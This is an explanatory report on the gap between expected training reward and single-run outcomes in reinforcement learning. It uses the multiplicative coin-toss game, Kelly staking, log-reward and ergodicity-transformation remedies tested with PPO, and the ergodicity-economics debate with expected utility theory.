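# Does average training reward predict what happens when an AI agent runs once?

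## What training reward measures and what a single deployment is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays a game or places bets, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes part of its environment's state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The environment then moves to a new state, partly because of the action and partly by chance, and the cycle repeats. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Developers have trained agents this way to beat champions at Go and the video game Dota 2, and to steer balloons in the stratosphere. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) discuss these examples in *Position*, a paper on what should happen to such agents after release.

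Developers training an agent track its average reward over many runs, but the person who later relies on the agent usually gets one run. How well the average predicts the result of that run depends on what was averaged and on what can happen in the run that never happened in training.

### From reward to expected return

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. In most current systems a neural network computes the policy, and training changes the numbers inside that network. A trajectory is one complete run: the states, actions and rewards in order. The sum of the rewards along it is the return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on the subject, writes the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ as

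$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\rho_0(s_0)$ is the chance of starting in state $s_0$. For every step one then multiplies by the chance that the policy picks action $a_t$ and by the chance that the environment moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ as a result. The expected return weights the return of each possible trajectory by this probability:

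$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \pi)\, R(\tau).$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest $J$. The developer controls only one of the factors that determine $J$, the policy $\pi$. The environment sets the starting states and the transition probabilities, so the same policy has a different expected return in a different environment.

Nobody can list every trajectory, so the algorithm samples them, usually in episodes. In each episode, the agent starts from fresh conditions and plays until the game ends or it reaches a step limit. It then starts over with nothing carried across. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for a fixed policy, each episode is an independent draw from the same distribution of returns, so an ordinary average of the draws estimates $J$.

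For tasks with no natural end, researchers multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, to keep the infinite sum finite. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two objectives, an undiscounted sum up to a fixed horizon and a discounted sum without one. Both are expected values. OpenAI notes that developers often aim for the undiscounted sum but use a discount factor when they estimate how good a state is. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37% and a reward 1,000 steps away at about 0.004%, so a loss that late barely affects training.

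The number on the training curve is a sample estimate of the expected return in the training environment over the training horizon. The sample, the environment and the horizon can each be a separate source of error. The sample estimate can be far off when rare episodes account for most of the expected return. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, trained one policy on a coin-toss game with a starting value of 100. The policy's mean final value was 115 over 100 runs and roughly 48,010 over a million runs.

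Training episodes can also be shorter than a deployment. Bowling and Elelimy observe that developers often cut naturally continuing environments, such as the building game Minecraft, into episodes for training. In a pole-balancing test, Baumann and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 100 steps and then tested them on episodes of 200. The training average was informative about the second 100 steps only to the extent that they resembled the first 100.

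### What changes when there is one run

Behdin and colleagues use "deployment" for putting a trained policy into its intended environment, where it makes real decisions. They call the usual practice "train-then-fix": developers train the policy, freeze it, and retrain only when performance drops. In their view, the famous successes of frozen policies came in settings that suited them, where the environment did not change or was easy to simulate, or the deployment was short or local. They think an agent with limited capacity should keep learning whenever a reward signal is available. They concede that some problems don't require this, since a checkers program that has solved the game gains nothing from further learning. Continued learning would not make average training reward a better predictor of what happens in deployment, though, because the agent would keep changing after the developers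 tested it.

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Live Once*, tried to state the single-run problem formally. Their example is a rescue robot that gets one attempt to fetch an object from a collapsed building, using experience of similar buildings or of the same building before the collapse. The agent receives data from a source environment and then lives one "life", without resets, in a target environment with different dynamics or starting states. The ordinary objective of reinforcement learning is an expectation over trajectories, whereas their single-life objective is the discounted sum of rewards along the one trajectory that happens.

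Methods built for episodes did poorly in their simulations. In a single life, an agent that blunders into an unfamiliar state has to find its own way back, whereas in episodic training it can wait for the reset. Their alternative rewards the agent for moving towards states that resemble good ones from its earlier experience. Across four simulated domains, it succeeded 20–60% more often than the methods they compared it with. But they assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, which excludes the permanent losses that would make a single life differ most from an average.

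Bowling and Elelimy go further, arguing that because real settings do not allow resets, it is "not even possible to estimate an expected sum of rewards" in them. This is true of one agent in one unrepeatable world, but too strong for an operator who releases a thousand similar robots into a thousand similar warehouses, since those runs are close to repeated draws. Simulators also allow resets, although the resulting estimate is for the simulator. Bowling and Elelimy propose judging an agent by how much it would have gained from changing its policy in the situations it actually met. They admit that this measure does not rank agents, and that benchmarks may still have to use expected return.

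### The mean, the typical run and the chance of ruin

Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 10, and another earns 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Both have an expected return of 10, so an algorithm that maximises expected return ranks them equally, even though a single run of the second will most likely earn nothing.

A third policy earns 12 in 99 runs out of 100 and loses 188 in the remaining one, so it also averages 10. Suppose a loss of 188 would bankrupt the operator.

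| Policy | Mean over many runs | Median run | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 100 one time in ten, otherwise nothing | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 12 in 99 runs of 100, otherwise a loss of 188 | 10 | 12 | 1% |

The three policies have the same mean, but the third has the best median and the highest chance of ruin. Which column matters depends on who is using the policy. An operator with ten thousand independent copies of the second policy can expect close to 100,000 in total, and may reasonably consider only the mean. The copies must be independent because if they all bet on the same season or fly through the same winter, they can all fail together. A passenger in a self-driving car can't rely on the mean alone. Baumann and colleagues imagine a driving policy that scores a high average because half of its journeys are very fast, even though the other half end in crashes.

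In the same example, one test run is enough to measure the first policy's mean reward. Ten runs of the second policy will produce no reward at all about 35% of the time, and even with a hundred runs, the estimated mean could easily fall anywhere between 4 and 16.

### When one long run matches the average

Most deployments consist of many steps, and this can make the average a good predictor of a single run. Suppose the second policy's gamble, a one in ten chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, is repeated independently at every step. After 1,000 steps a run has collected 10,000 on average, and about 95 runs in 100 end between 8,100 and 11,900, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out within a run. Suppose instead that a single draw at the start decides the whole run, so that one run in ten earns 100 at every step and the others never earn anything. The average across runs is still 10 at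 any given step, but each run averages either 100 or 0, however long it lasts.

Ergodicity is the name for the property that the first arrangement has and the second lacks. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if, for every time step $t$ and every run $i$,

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_t^{(j)} \;=\; \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k^{(i)}$$

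with probability one, where $r_t^{(j)}$ is the reward at step $t$ of run $j$. On the left is the ensemble average: stop the clock at step $t$ and average over more and more separate runs. On the right is the time average: follow run $i$ alone for longer and longer. If both equal some number $\rho$, the expected return over $T$ steps is $\rho T$, and the return of a single long run, divided by $T$, settles at $\rho$ too.

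Many systems need time to settle, so the paper also uses a weaker notion, asymptotic ergodicity, which requires the ensemble average to match the time average only late in the run. Two theorems give conditions under which the averages agree. Both assume a fixed policy, finitely many states and actions, constant transition probabilities, and a reward that depends only on the current action and transition.

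- Theorem 4.1 gives agreement at every step. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, it must not move through the states in a fixed cycle, and the run must begin in a state drawn at random from the mix of states that prevails in the long run.
- Theorem 4.2 gives agreement in the long run. The starting state no longer matters. Every run must end up circulating in the same set of states, again without a fixed cycle.

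These conditions are sufficient but, as Baumann and colleagues note, not necessary. For example, if every reward is the same, the averages agree in any environment.

Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that moves between two states with even odds, earning +1 in one and −1 in the other. They wrongly conclude that the average reward over a single long run differs from the expected reward because the variance of the return grows without limit. The variance does grow, but the return grows only like the square root of the number of steps, so the run's average reward per step goes to 0, which is also the expected reward. Theorem 4.1 of the later paper covers this case.

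A process can also be ergodic under the weaker definition and still be certain to end in ruin. If every run eventually enters the same state and can never leave it, the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, and both averages converge to the reward in that state. For a machine that is certain to break down eventually, both are zero. The 2026 paper lists such absorbing states among the things that break ergodicity, and they do violate the conditions of Theorem 4.1, but not the weaker definition. That definition also concerns infinitely long runs, while real deployments stop. The paper leaves open how ergodicity relates to the discounted sums that most algorithms use.

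### Four ways for the average and the run to part

Path dependence means that earlier events in a run change what can happen later, even though the rules stay the same. A gambler who has lost half of his money has half as much to stake. When a ride-hailing service sends a driver across town, it changes which riders it can serve next, an effect Behdin and colleagues discuss for Lyft. The coin-toss game isolates path dependence because its odds are known and fixed, and its rules are the same during and after training. Language-model agents on long tasks show path dependence less cleanly. An early mistake in one continuous run is still present in later steps, whereas a benchmark of separate tasks starts each task without earlier mistakes.

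Ruin is a loss from which the run cannot recover. Episodic training limits this loss, because an agent that destroys itself loses only the rest of that episode and starts the next one intact. A delivery robot with a small chance of being destroyed on every trip is an example that shows this effect on its own. Testing can also miss failures that are rare per run but likely to occur over a large number of runs. If a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about nine times in ten, while a service that handles a million runs would have about a hundred such failures on average.

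Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in deployment. In the formula for $P(\tau \mid \pi)$, the starting states or the transition probabilities change while the policy stays the same. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) isolate this shift in the video game CoinRun. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then tested them on levels where it was elsewhere. The stratospheric balloons are a real-world example, because their controller learned in simulation and then flew in real winds with its policy fixed.

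Non-stationarity is change over time in the rules or probabilities of the environment itself, as when a robot's joints wear out over a year. If the simulator used to train the robot had the wrong value for friction, that is distribution shift, because the mismatch is present from the start of deployment. Behdin and colleagues use "non-stationarity" more broadly and count four sources of it after deployment: the agent's own actions, outside changes such as seasons or ageing hardware, goals that people revise, and situations that never came up in training. In this report's terms, the first is largely path dependence and the last is distribution shift.

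*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests language models under conditions that change over time, by having them bet through a season of English football. The paper notes that a chess knight moves the same way in every game, but an athlete's ability changes after a long injury, and home advantage in European football weakened when pandemic restrictions kept crowds away. KellyBench does not isolate the effect of this non-stationarity, because the models also bet from a bankroll that carries over from one matchday to the next, so losses compound and a run can end in ruin. Only 3 of the 25 runs finished with a gain.

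## The coin-toss game: a growing average and a shrinking typical run

The coin-toss game is a simple example of path dependence. The version that reinforcement-learning researchers use appears in Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*. A player bets all their wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads increases that wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%.

A player who starts with 100 has 225 after two heads, 36 after two tails, and 90 after one of each in either order. The four sequences are equally likely. Three of them leave the player with less than 100, even though the average result of 110.25 makes the game look worth playing.

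### The mean and the median

Each toss multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance, so the mean factor is $(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05$. Because the tosses are independent, mean wealth after $T$ rounds is $100 \times 1.05^T$.

A single run depends on how many heads it gets. With $H$ heads in $T$ rounds, wealth is

$$W_T = 100 \times 1.5^{H} \times 0.6^{\,T-H}.$$

In a long run, about half the tosses are heads. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so the typical factor per round is $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$, a loss of about 5%.

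To finish ahead, a run needs heads on more than 55.7% of its tosses. Over 100 rounds that means at least 56 heads, which happens about 14% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds it means at least 558, which happens about once in 7,000 runs. Longer runs are less likely to finish ahead because their share of heads is usually closer to half.

| Rounds at full stake | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
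|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110.25 | 90 | 25% |
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 38% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ | 0.014% |

The typical run shrinks because the player bets a share of their wealth. Peters and Gell-Mann compare this game with one in which the player wins or loses fixed amounts. Suppose the player always bets 100, whatever their wealth, and can borrow when short. Each toss then adds 50 or subtracts 40, and after 1,000 rounds the mean is 5,100, with about 95% of runs between 2,300 and 7,900. Good and bad luck average out because a loss doesn't shrink the next bet. In the original game, recovering from a 40% loss takes a 67% gain, but heads adds only 50%.

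Taking the logarithm of wealth turns the compounding game back into one with fixed gains and losses. Heads adds 0.405 to the logarithm and tails subtracts 0.511, however rich the player is. The average change along one long run therefore settles at $-0.053$ per round, the same as the average over many separate runs, which makes changes in log wealth ergodic. Changes in wealth itself are not ergodic, because the expected gain in round $t$ is $5 \times 1.05^{t-1}$ and keeps growing, while the average gain per round along any one run goes to zero. A player whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would also turn the game down, which is one reason some economists think expected utility theory already answers the puzzle.

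### Why sampling does not find the mean

Young (2009), in *Large deviations*, gives the more extreme example of a product of $N$ numbers, each 0 or 2 with equal chance. Only one of the $2^N$ possible sequences avoids a zero, and its product is $2^N$, so the mean is 1 although almost every product is 0. For $N = 20$, only one sequence in about a million contributes to the mean.

In the coin-toss game, one can work out which runs the mean rests on by multiplying the probability of $H$ heads by the wealth they produce:

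$$\binom{T}{H}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{T} 1.5^{H}\, 0.6^{\,T-H} \;=\; 1.05^{T}\binom{T}{H}\left(\tfrac57\right)^{H}\left(\tfrac27\right)^{T-H}.$$

The right-hand side is the mean growth factor times the probability of getting $H$ heads from a biased coin that lands heads with probability 5/7. Over 1,000 rounds, the mean therefore comes mostly from runs with around 714 heads, and runs with at least 686 heads contribute about 98% of it. A fair coin produces 686 or more heads about once in $10^{32}$ runs.

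The true mean after 1,000 rounds is about $10^{23}$, but the average over 100,000 simulated runs would usually be below 1,000. Even the luckiest of those runs would typically have about 570 heads and finish with several million. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 10% would take about 440 runs for a game of 10 rounds, 2 billion for 100 rounds and $10^{75}$ for 1,000 rounds. *Random multiplicative processes*, an exercise from Clark University, warns students that as they add trials, the average jumps whenever a rare event turns up and settles only once they have sampled enough of those events.

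### The best stake

Now let the player bet only a fraction $F$ of their wealth on each toss. Heads multiplies wealth by $1 + 0.5F$ and tails by $1 - 0.4F$. The mean factor is $1 + 0.05F$, which is largest when the player bets everything. The growth rate is

$$g(F) = \tfrac12\ln(1 + 0.5F) + \tfrac12\ln(1 - 0.4F) = \tfrac12\ln\left(1 + 0.1F - 0.2F^2\right).$$

The last bracket has derivative $0.1 - 0.4F$, which is zero at $F = 0.25$, so $g$ is largest at that stake. Its value is then $g = \tfrac12\ln 1.0125 \approx 0.0062$, or growth of about 0.6% per round. Staking the fraction that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth is called the Kelly criterion.

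| Stake | Growth of the mean per round | Growth of the median per round | Median after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.40% | 5,400 |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% | 49,800 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | 100 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ |

In a typical run, a player who stakes half their wealth each round breaks even, and one who stakes more loses money. Even at the best stake, 25%, about 4% of runs have less than they started with after 1,000 rounds. Baumann and colleagues derive the same stake in their 2023 paper, but they call $100 \times 1.006^T$ the expected return at that stake when it is actually the median. The mean grows by 1.25% per round.

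### What PPO learned

A learning algorithm learns from samples rather than the true mean, so none of this proves that it would choose a bad stake. Baumann and colleagues tested whether one would, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. At each toss the agent chose a stake between 0 and 100% of its wealth, and its reward was the resulting change in wealth. They trained it with default settings for 100,000 episodes, then ran the trained policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses each, starting every run with a wealth of 100.

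The median final wealth was 0.00025. A few very successful runs account for the much higher mean of 115, and for its rise to about 48,010 over a million runs. PPO bet so much that a typical run lost nearly all its wealth, but it had not learned to bet everything, since the median would then have been around $10^{-21}$.

Baumann and colleagues think that a few very lucky training episodes led the algorithm to overvalue risky stakes. There may also be a simpler cause. A few thousand tosses are enough to show that each toss gains about 5% of the stake on average. An algorithm that receives a reward after every toss can therefore learn that higher stakes earn more on average, without ever sampling the runs that dominate the mean over 1,000 rounds.

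They then trained PPO again with one change. The reward for each toss was now the change in the logarithm of wealth:

$$\tilde r_t = \ln W_t - \ln W_{t-1}.$$

These rewards add up to $\ln(W_T/W_0)$, so an agent that maximises their expected sum also maximises the growth rate. Over 100 runs, the new policy's median final wealth was 5,645 and its mean was 15,883. This mean was higher than the old policy's, even though the old training was meant to maximise mean wealth. Over a million runs the old policy had the higher mean, as the theory predicts, but someone who runs the agent once, or even a hundred times, is unlikely to benefit from that.

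Both log-reward figures fit a constant stake of about 10%, well below the 25% that would have given a median of nearly 50,000. So PPO had the right target with log rewards but did not reach it. In some other training runs, the agent got stuck at a stake of zero and kept its original 100. The exact numbers varied between training runs, but log rewards consistently gave the better result.

### Why average-reward reinforcement learning does not help

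A natural response is to judge the policy by its reward per step over a very long run. Average-reward reinforcement learning does something close to this. Its objective is

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

The objective takes the expectation over all runs before taking the limit as time grows. In the coin-toss game, the expected sum is $100\,[(1+0.05F)^T - 1]$. It increases with $F$ for every $T$, so the agent should still bet everything, as Baumann and colleagues pointed out in 2026.

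Following one run first would separate the winning stakes from the ruinous ones, but it would not distinguish a stake of 10% from one of 25%. For any stake between 0 and 50%, a single run's wealth eventually grows exponentially, and its average reward per round goes to infinity. If the stake is above 50%, the run's wealth vanishes and its average reward goes to zero. Because the average goes to infinity at both 10% and 25%, comparing those two stakes requires the growth rate.

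### Learning the transformation from data

The logarithm works here because the researchers knew that wealth compounds. An agent in a new environment usually doesn't know how its rewards depend on what it has collected so far. Baumann and colleagues therefore estimate a suitable function $h$ from data and reward the agent for changes in $h(W)$. They call $h$ an ergodicity transformation, because changes in the transformed quantity should have the same average along one run as across many. For the coin toss, the procedure is:

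1. Play one run at full stake and record the wealth after every toss.
2. For every toss, plot the logarithm of the squared change in wealth against the wealth before the toss. Fit a smooth curve through the points and undo the logarithm. The result, $v(u)$, estimates the typical squared change when wealth is $u$.
3. Compute $h(x) = \int^x \frac{du}{\sqrt{v(u)}}$.
4. Train PPO with the reward $h(W_t) - h(W_{t-1})$.

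The function $h$ rises slowly where changes in wealth tend to be large, which evens out the steps. In the coin-toss game at full stake, the squared change is either $0.25u^2$ or $0.16u^2$, so $v(u)$ is proportional to $u^2$ and its square root to $u$. The integral of $1/u$ is the logarithm, so with enough data the procedure should recover the logarithm, which is the right function here, without anyone specifying it in advance.

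PPO trained in this way reached a median of 17,517 and a mean of 956,884 over 100 runs. That is better than with the exact logarithm, but results varied so much between training runs that this is weak evidence that the learned function is better. The procedure also makes the steps similar only in variance. For the two averages to agree, the theory requires the steps to be independent and identically distributed, which is a stronger condition and harder to check from data.

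A transformation of the wrong shape can fail completely. Researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, who train agents to avoid variable outcomes, often use an exponential function instead. When Baumann and colleagues tried it on the coin toss, the risk-averse version consistently learned to bet nothing, and the risk-seeking version produced numbers too large for the computer to handle. They show that the exponential suits returns that rise quickly and then level off, as when a robot arm covers most of the distance to its target and then makes small corrections, whereas compounding wealth rises slowly at first and then faster.

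The procedure needs a recorded run before it can compute $h$, so an algorithm that updates its policy after every step cannot use it in its present form. It also assumes that the right transformation depends only on the return so far. This is true in the coin-toss game, where the logarithm works at any stake. In a more complex task, the right transformation may depend on the agent's situation and actions.

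### Adding a growth term to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the ordinary objective and add a second term to it:

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = (1-\lambda)\,J_\gamma(\pi) + \lambda\,g(\pi).$$

Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest $J_\lambda$, which combines the expected discounted return $J_\gamma(\pi)$ with $g(\pi)$, the growth rate along a single endless run. The developer chooses the weight on growth, $\lambda$, from 0, where the agent trains as usual, to 1, where only growth counts.

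The agent then has to estimate the growth rate from rewards. When returns compound, the geometric mean of the growth factors does this: for the coin toss, the geometric mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is the familiar 0.949. In most tasks, though, returns can be negative, and a geometric mean involves taking roots. Sheng and Baumann replace it with a modified version. They add up the rewards over a window of $N$ steps to get a total $\hat R$, and then compute

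$$\hat G = \mathrm{sgn}(\hat R)\,|\hat R|^{1/N},$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps the plus or minus sign. With $N = 2$, a total of 100 counts as 10 and a total of 10,000 counts as 100, so a rare windfall has much less influence on what the agent learns.

They build this into Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. The agent collects $N$ steps of experience and computes both the ordinary discounted reward and $\hat G$. It combines the two using $\lambda$, adds its estimate for the state it has reached, and moves its old estimate partway towards the result. When it acts, it picks the action with the highest estimate.

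The proof that the geometric mean equals the growth rate covers a standard model of random compounding, not the modified version. The modification shrinks large losses as much as large gains, so a loss of 10,000 counts as $-100$. With a logarithm, by contrast, the penalty for losses grows without limit as wealth approaches zero. $\hat G$ may therefore not protect an agent from ruin in general. Baumann and colleagues do report that an agent with $\lambda = 1$ learned a winning strategy on the coin toss. So far the algorithm works only with a limited set of actions, and developers have to tune both $\lambda$ and $N$.

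### Repeating the decision within an episode

Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, keep the same reward and objective and change only the length of the training episode. In ordinary training on their task, the agent makes one decision, sees the result and starts again. In their version, it faces the same decision $M$ times in a row, and its wealth carries over from one round to the next.

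They first gave the agent a choice between two actions. The safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2. The risky action doubles wealth with probability $1-p$ and halves it with probability $p$. An agent that maximises expected wealth should take the risk as long as $p$ is below

$$p_E = \frac{2 - 1.2}{2 - 0.5} \approx 0.53,$$

while an agent that maximises growth should stop at

$$p_T = \frac{\ln 2 - \ln 1.2}{\ln 2 - \ln 0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

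Between these values, the two goals conflict. At $p = 0.45$, for example, the risky action multiplies wealth by 1.325 on average but by only about 1.07 per round in a typical long run, which is worse than the safe action's 1.2.

Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 agents for each setting, using a small neural network to estimate the values of the two actions. The agents switched to the safe action near $p_E$ when each episode had one decision, but the switching point quickly moved towards $p_T$ when the decision was repeated.

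In a second test, the agent chose what fraction of its wealth to invest in an asset that either tripled or lost 80%. The Kelly fraction depends on the probability $p$ of a gain:

$$f^* = \frac{2.8p - 0.8}{1.6},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. At even odds it is 37.5%. An agent that maximises expected wealth should instead invest everything as soon as $p$ exceeds about 29%. The researchers trained a pair of networks, one to choose the fraction and one to estimate how good the result would be, for 100,000 episodes with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds each. Single-round training led to something close to the all-or-nothing policy, and with more rounds the agents came close to the Kelly fraction. Training one agent to handle every value of $p$ also worked, but it was less stable and needed more and longer episodes.

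It is odd that this works, because repetition does not change which policy has the highest mean. If investing everything gives the highest expected wealth after one round, it also does so after 20. But repetition does change how often the agent sees the runs that contribute most to the mean. If the asset is equally likely to gain or lose and the agent always invests everything for 20 rounds, runs with at least 18 gains account for about 87% of its mean wealth but occur only once in about 5,000 episodes. In 100,000 episodes, the agent would see around 20 of them. Verbruggen and colleagues accept that typical outcomes dominate the agent's experience.

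So the method relies on the mean being hard to estimate from samples. An agent that learned perfectly from unlimited data would go back to investing everything. This may not matter much in practice, since with enough rounds no realistic amount of training would let the agent estimate the mean. But with too few rounds, the agent can still learn the expected-value policy, and the right number depends on how variable the rewards are and how long training lasts. A log reward doesn't have this dependence, because its mean is the growth rate however much data the agent collects.

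### Cart-pole, reacher and lunar lander

Developers don't need reinforcement learning for a coin toss, so tests on other tasks are more useful. Baumann and colleagues added their learned transformation to REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that updates the policy only after a full episode, and recomputed the transformation from each episode. They compared this version with ordinary REINFORCE on two simulated control tasks, with five runs of each.

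In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. For the test, the researchers doubled the length of both the episodes and the pole. The agents trained with the transformation came slightly closer to the maximum score of 200 than the ordinary ones. In reacher, the agent moves a jointed arm so that its tip reaches a target, and the researchers made one section of the arm 50% longer for the test. Both kinds of agent improved during training, but in the test the agents trained with the transformation still did the task, while the ordinary ones scored close to the minimum.

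Sheng and Baumann tested their growth term on cart-pole and on lunar lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft without wasting fuel. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning that looks the same number of steps ahead. The median score was higher for every non-zero $\lambda$ they tried in lunar lander and for most of them in cart-pole. Mean scores improved too. By their description, however, the lunar-lander agents differed in more than $\lambda$, because the ordinary agent learned from overlapping windows of experience and the new one from separate windows.

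These results show that the methods can improve scores on standard tasks. They are much weaker evidence that the improvement came from replacing a misleading average with the growth rate. Neither cart-pole nor reacher involves compounding as the coin toss does, and the reacher result is mainly about coping with a different arm, a case of distribution shift. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the transformation may also help because transformed returns grow more steadily, which should make them easier for the usual algorithms to learn from. If that is why scores rose, the transformation would help even where the average predicts a single run well.

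Researchers disagree about whether cart-pole's rewards are ergodic. The 2023 paper calls them non-ergodic because the episode ends for good when the pole drops, while Sheng and Baumann call them relatively ergodic. In their 2026 review of all three remedies, Baumann and colleagues say that researchers have tried them only in fairly simple environments and that extending them will take significant work. They also note that nobody has a principled way to measure how non-ergodic a benchmark is. Researchers could use such a measure to check whether the remedies help most on tasks where the two averages differ most.

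## The dispute over whether expected value is the wrong target

The remedies tried on the coin-toss game draw on ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. Peters and his collaborators argue that economists average over imaginary parallel outcomes when they should follow one person through time. Many economists answer that expected utility theory, their standard account of choice under risk, never made that mistake. Both sides can explain why a sensible person refuses to bet everything on each toss, but they disagree about whether the reason is the rules of the game or what the person wants.

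### The case for following one person through time

In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens considered a choice between two closed hands, one holding 3 shillings and the other 7, and judged the offer to be worth 5 shillings. Peters and Gell-Mann ask when that average should matter to someone who will get either 3 or 7. They answer that it matters if the person belongs to a large group that shares its winnings, so that everyone receives about 5, or if the quantity being averaged is ergodic, so that one person who faces the choice many times averages about 5 per round. They set the first case aside because decision theory is about individuals.

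In the second case, the quantity to average depends on how one gamble leads to the next. Huygens was right if gains and losses add up, but if they compound, as in the coin-toss game, the quantity to average is the change in the logarithm of wealth. People can choose which gambles to take but not how the results build up, so the logarithm reflects their circumstances and would apply equally to a cautious person and a reckless one.

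In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Adamou extend this to other kinds of growth. For each kind, they derive a function called the ergodicity transformation and propose maximising its expected change. For example, if the typical size of a change in wealth grows with the square root of wealth, the transformation is roughly the square root of wealth. Baumann and colleagues later estimated the ergodicity transformation from data.

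Their approach gives a new reading of an old puzzle, the St Petersburg lottery. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes $n$ tosses, the payout is $2^{n-1}$ dollars. Each possible value of $n$ contributes half a dollar to the expected payout, so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much for a ticket. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli suggested that people value money by its logarithm. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, arrives at a logarithm without assuming anything about how people value money. For a player with wealth $w$ who pays $c$ per ticket, the growth rate is

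$$g = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^n}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{w - c + 2^{n-1}}{w}\right).$$

Setting $g$ to zero gives the highest price worth paying for a ticket, which is about \$5.50 for a player with \$500 and about \$10.40 for one with \$500,000. According to Bernoulli, the richer player pays more because each dollar means less to them, whereas Peters's explanation is that the ticket costs them a smaller share of their wealth.

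Peters and Gell-Mann also found a mistake in a respected textbook. Chernoff and Moses wrote in 1959 that it is wise to repeat a game many times if it is favourable in expectation, because one's money is bound to increase. The coin-toss game is a counterexample. Peters and Gell-Mann think economists make such mistakes because they treat gambles as one-off events outside time. A real gamble changes what a person can do next: "If we lose our house, we cannot bet the house again." They concede that their methods are of little use for a gamble with nothing after it, such as a last bet by someone about to die.

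### What expected utility theory assumes

In expected utility theory, a person choosing between gambles picks the one with the highest $\sum_j p_j U(x_j)$, where $p_j$ is the chance of receiving an amount of money $x_j$ and the utility function $U$ gives each amount a value. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), Peters claims that economists who use this formula implicitly assume ergodicity. Doctor, Wakker and Wang, in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), reply that the formula involves no assumption about time. One person may make the choice once, and nobody has to receive the average. People imagine outcomes that never happen whenever they weigh a risk, and this doesn't require parallel universes.

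The usual justification for the formula is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition, independence, requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another keeps that preference when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome. None of the conditions involves repeating a gamble or averaging over people.

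The economists are right that expected utility theory does not depend on the error Chernoff and Moses made about repeated games. Peters and Gell-Mann have a better complaint, which is that the theory is circular, since an economist puts a person's preferences into $U$ and gets the same preferences out. The theory does constrain choices, because a utility function fitted to one set of gambles also implies choices among others, but it doesn't determine how much risk a person or a developer should accept.

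In the coin-toss game, someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth stakes 25% each round, as a growth maximiser does, so watching them play can't settle which theory is right. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, regard ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation "with a new metaphysical justification". They also argue that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory. The two approaches can recommend the same stake in one game and still be incompatible, because a growth maximiser switches to a different function when the rules of growth change, while expected utility theorists usually assume that a person's utility function stays the same.

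Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in their *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, say that Ford and Kay misread the theory as applying only where no measurable uncertainty remains, when in fact it covers situations where uncertainty is large. The coin-toss game shows how both descriptions can seem right. After 1,000 rounds at a stake of 25%, about 95% of runs have grown at between −0.07% and 1.3% per round, a narrow range that keeps shrinking as the game goes on. In money, the same runs have turned 100 into anything between about 50 and 50 million, and that range keeps widening. A person who cares about money still has to decide how much of that spread to accept.

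### When an owner may prefer the higher mean

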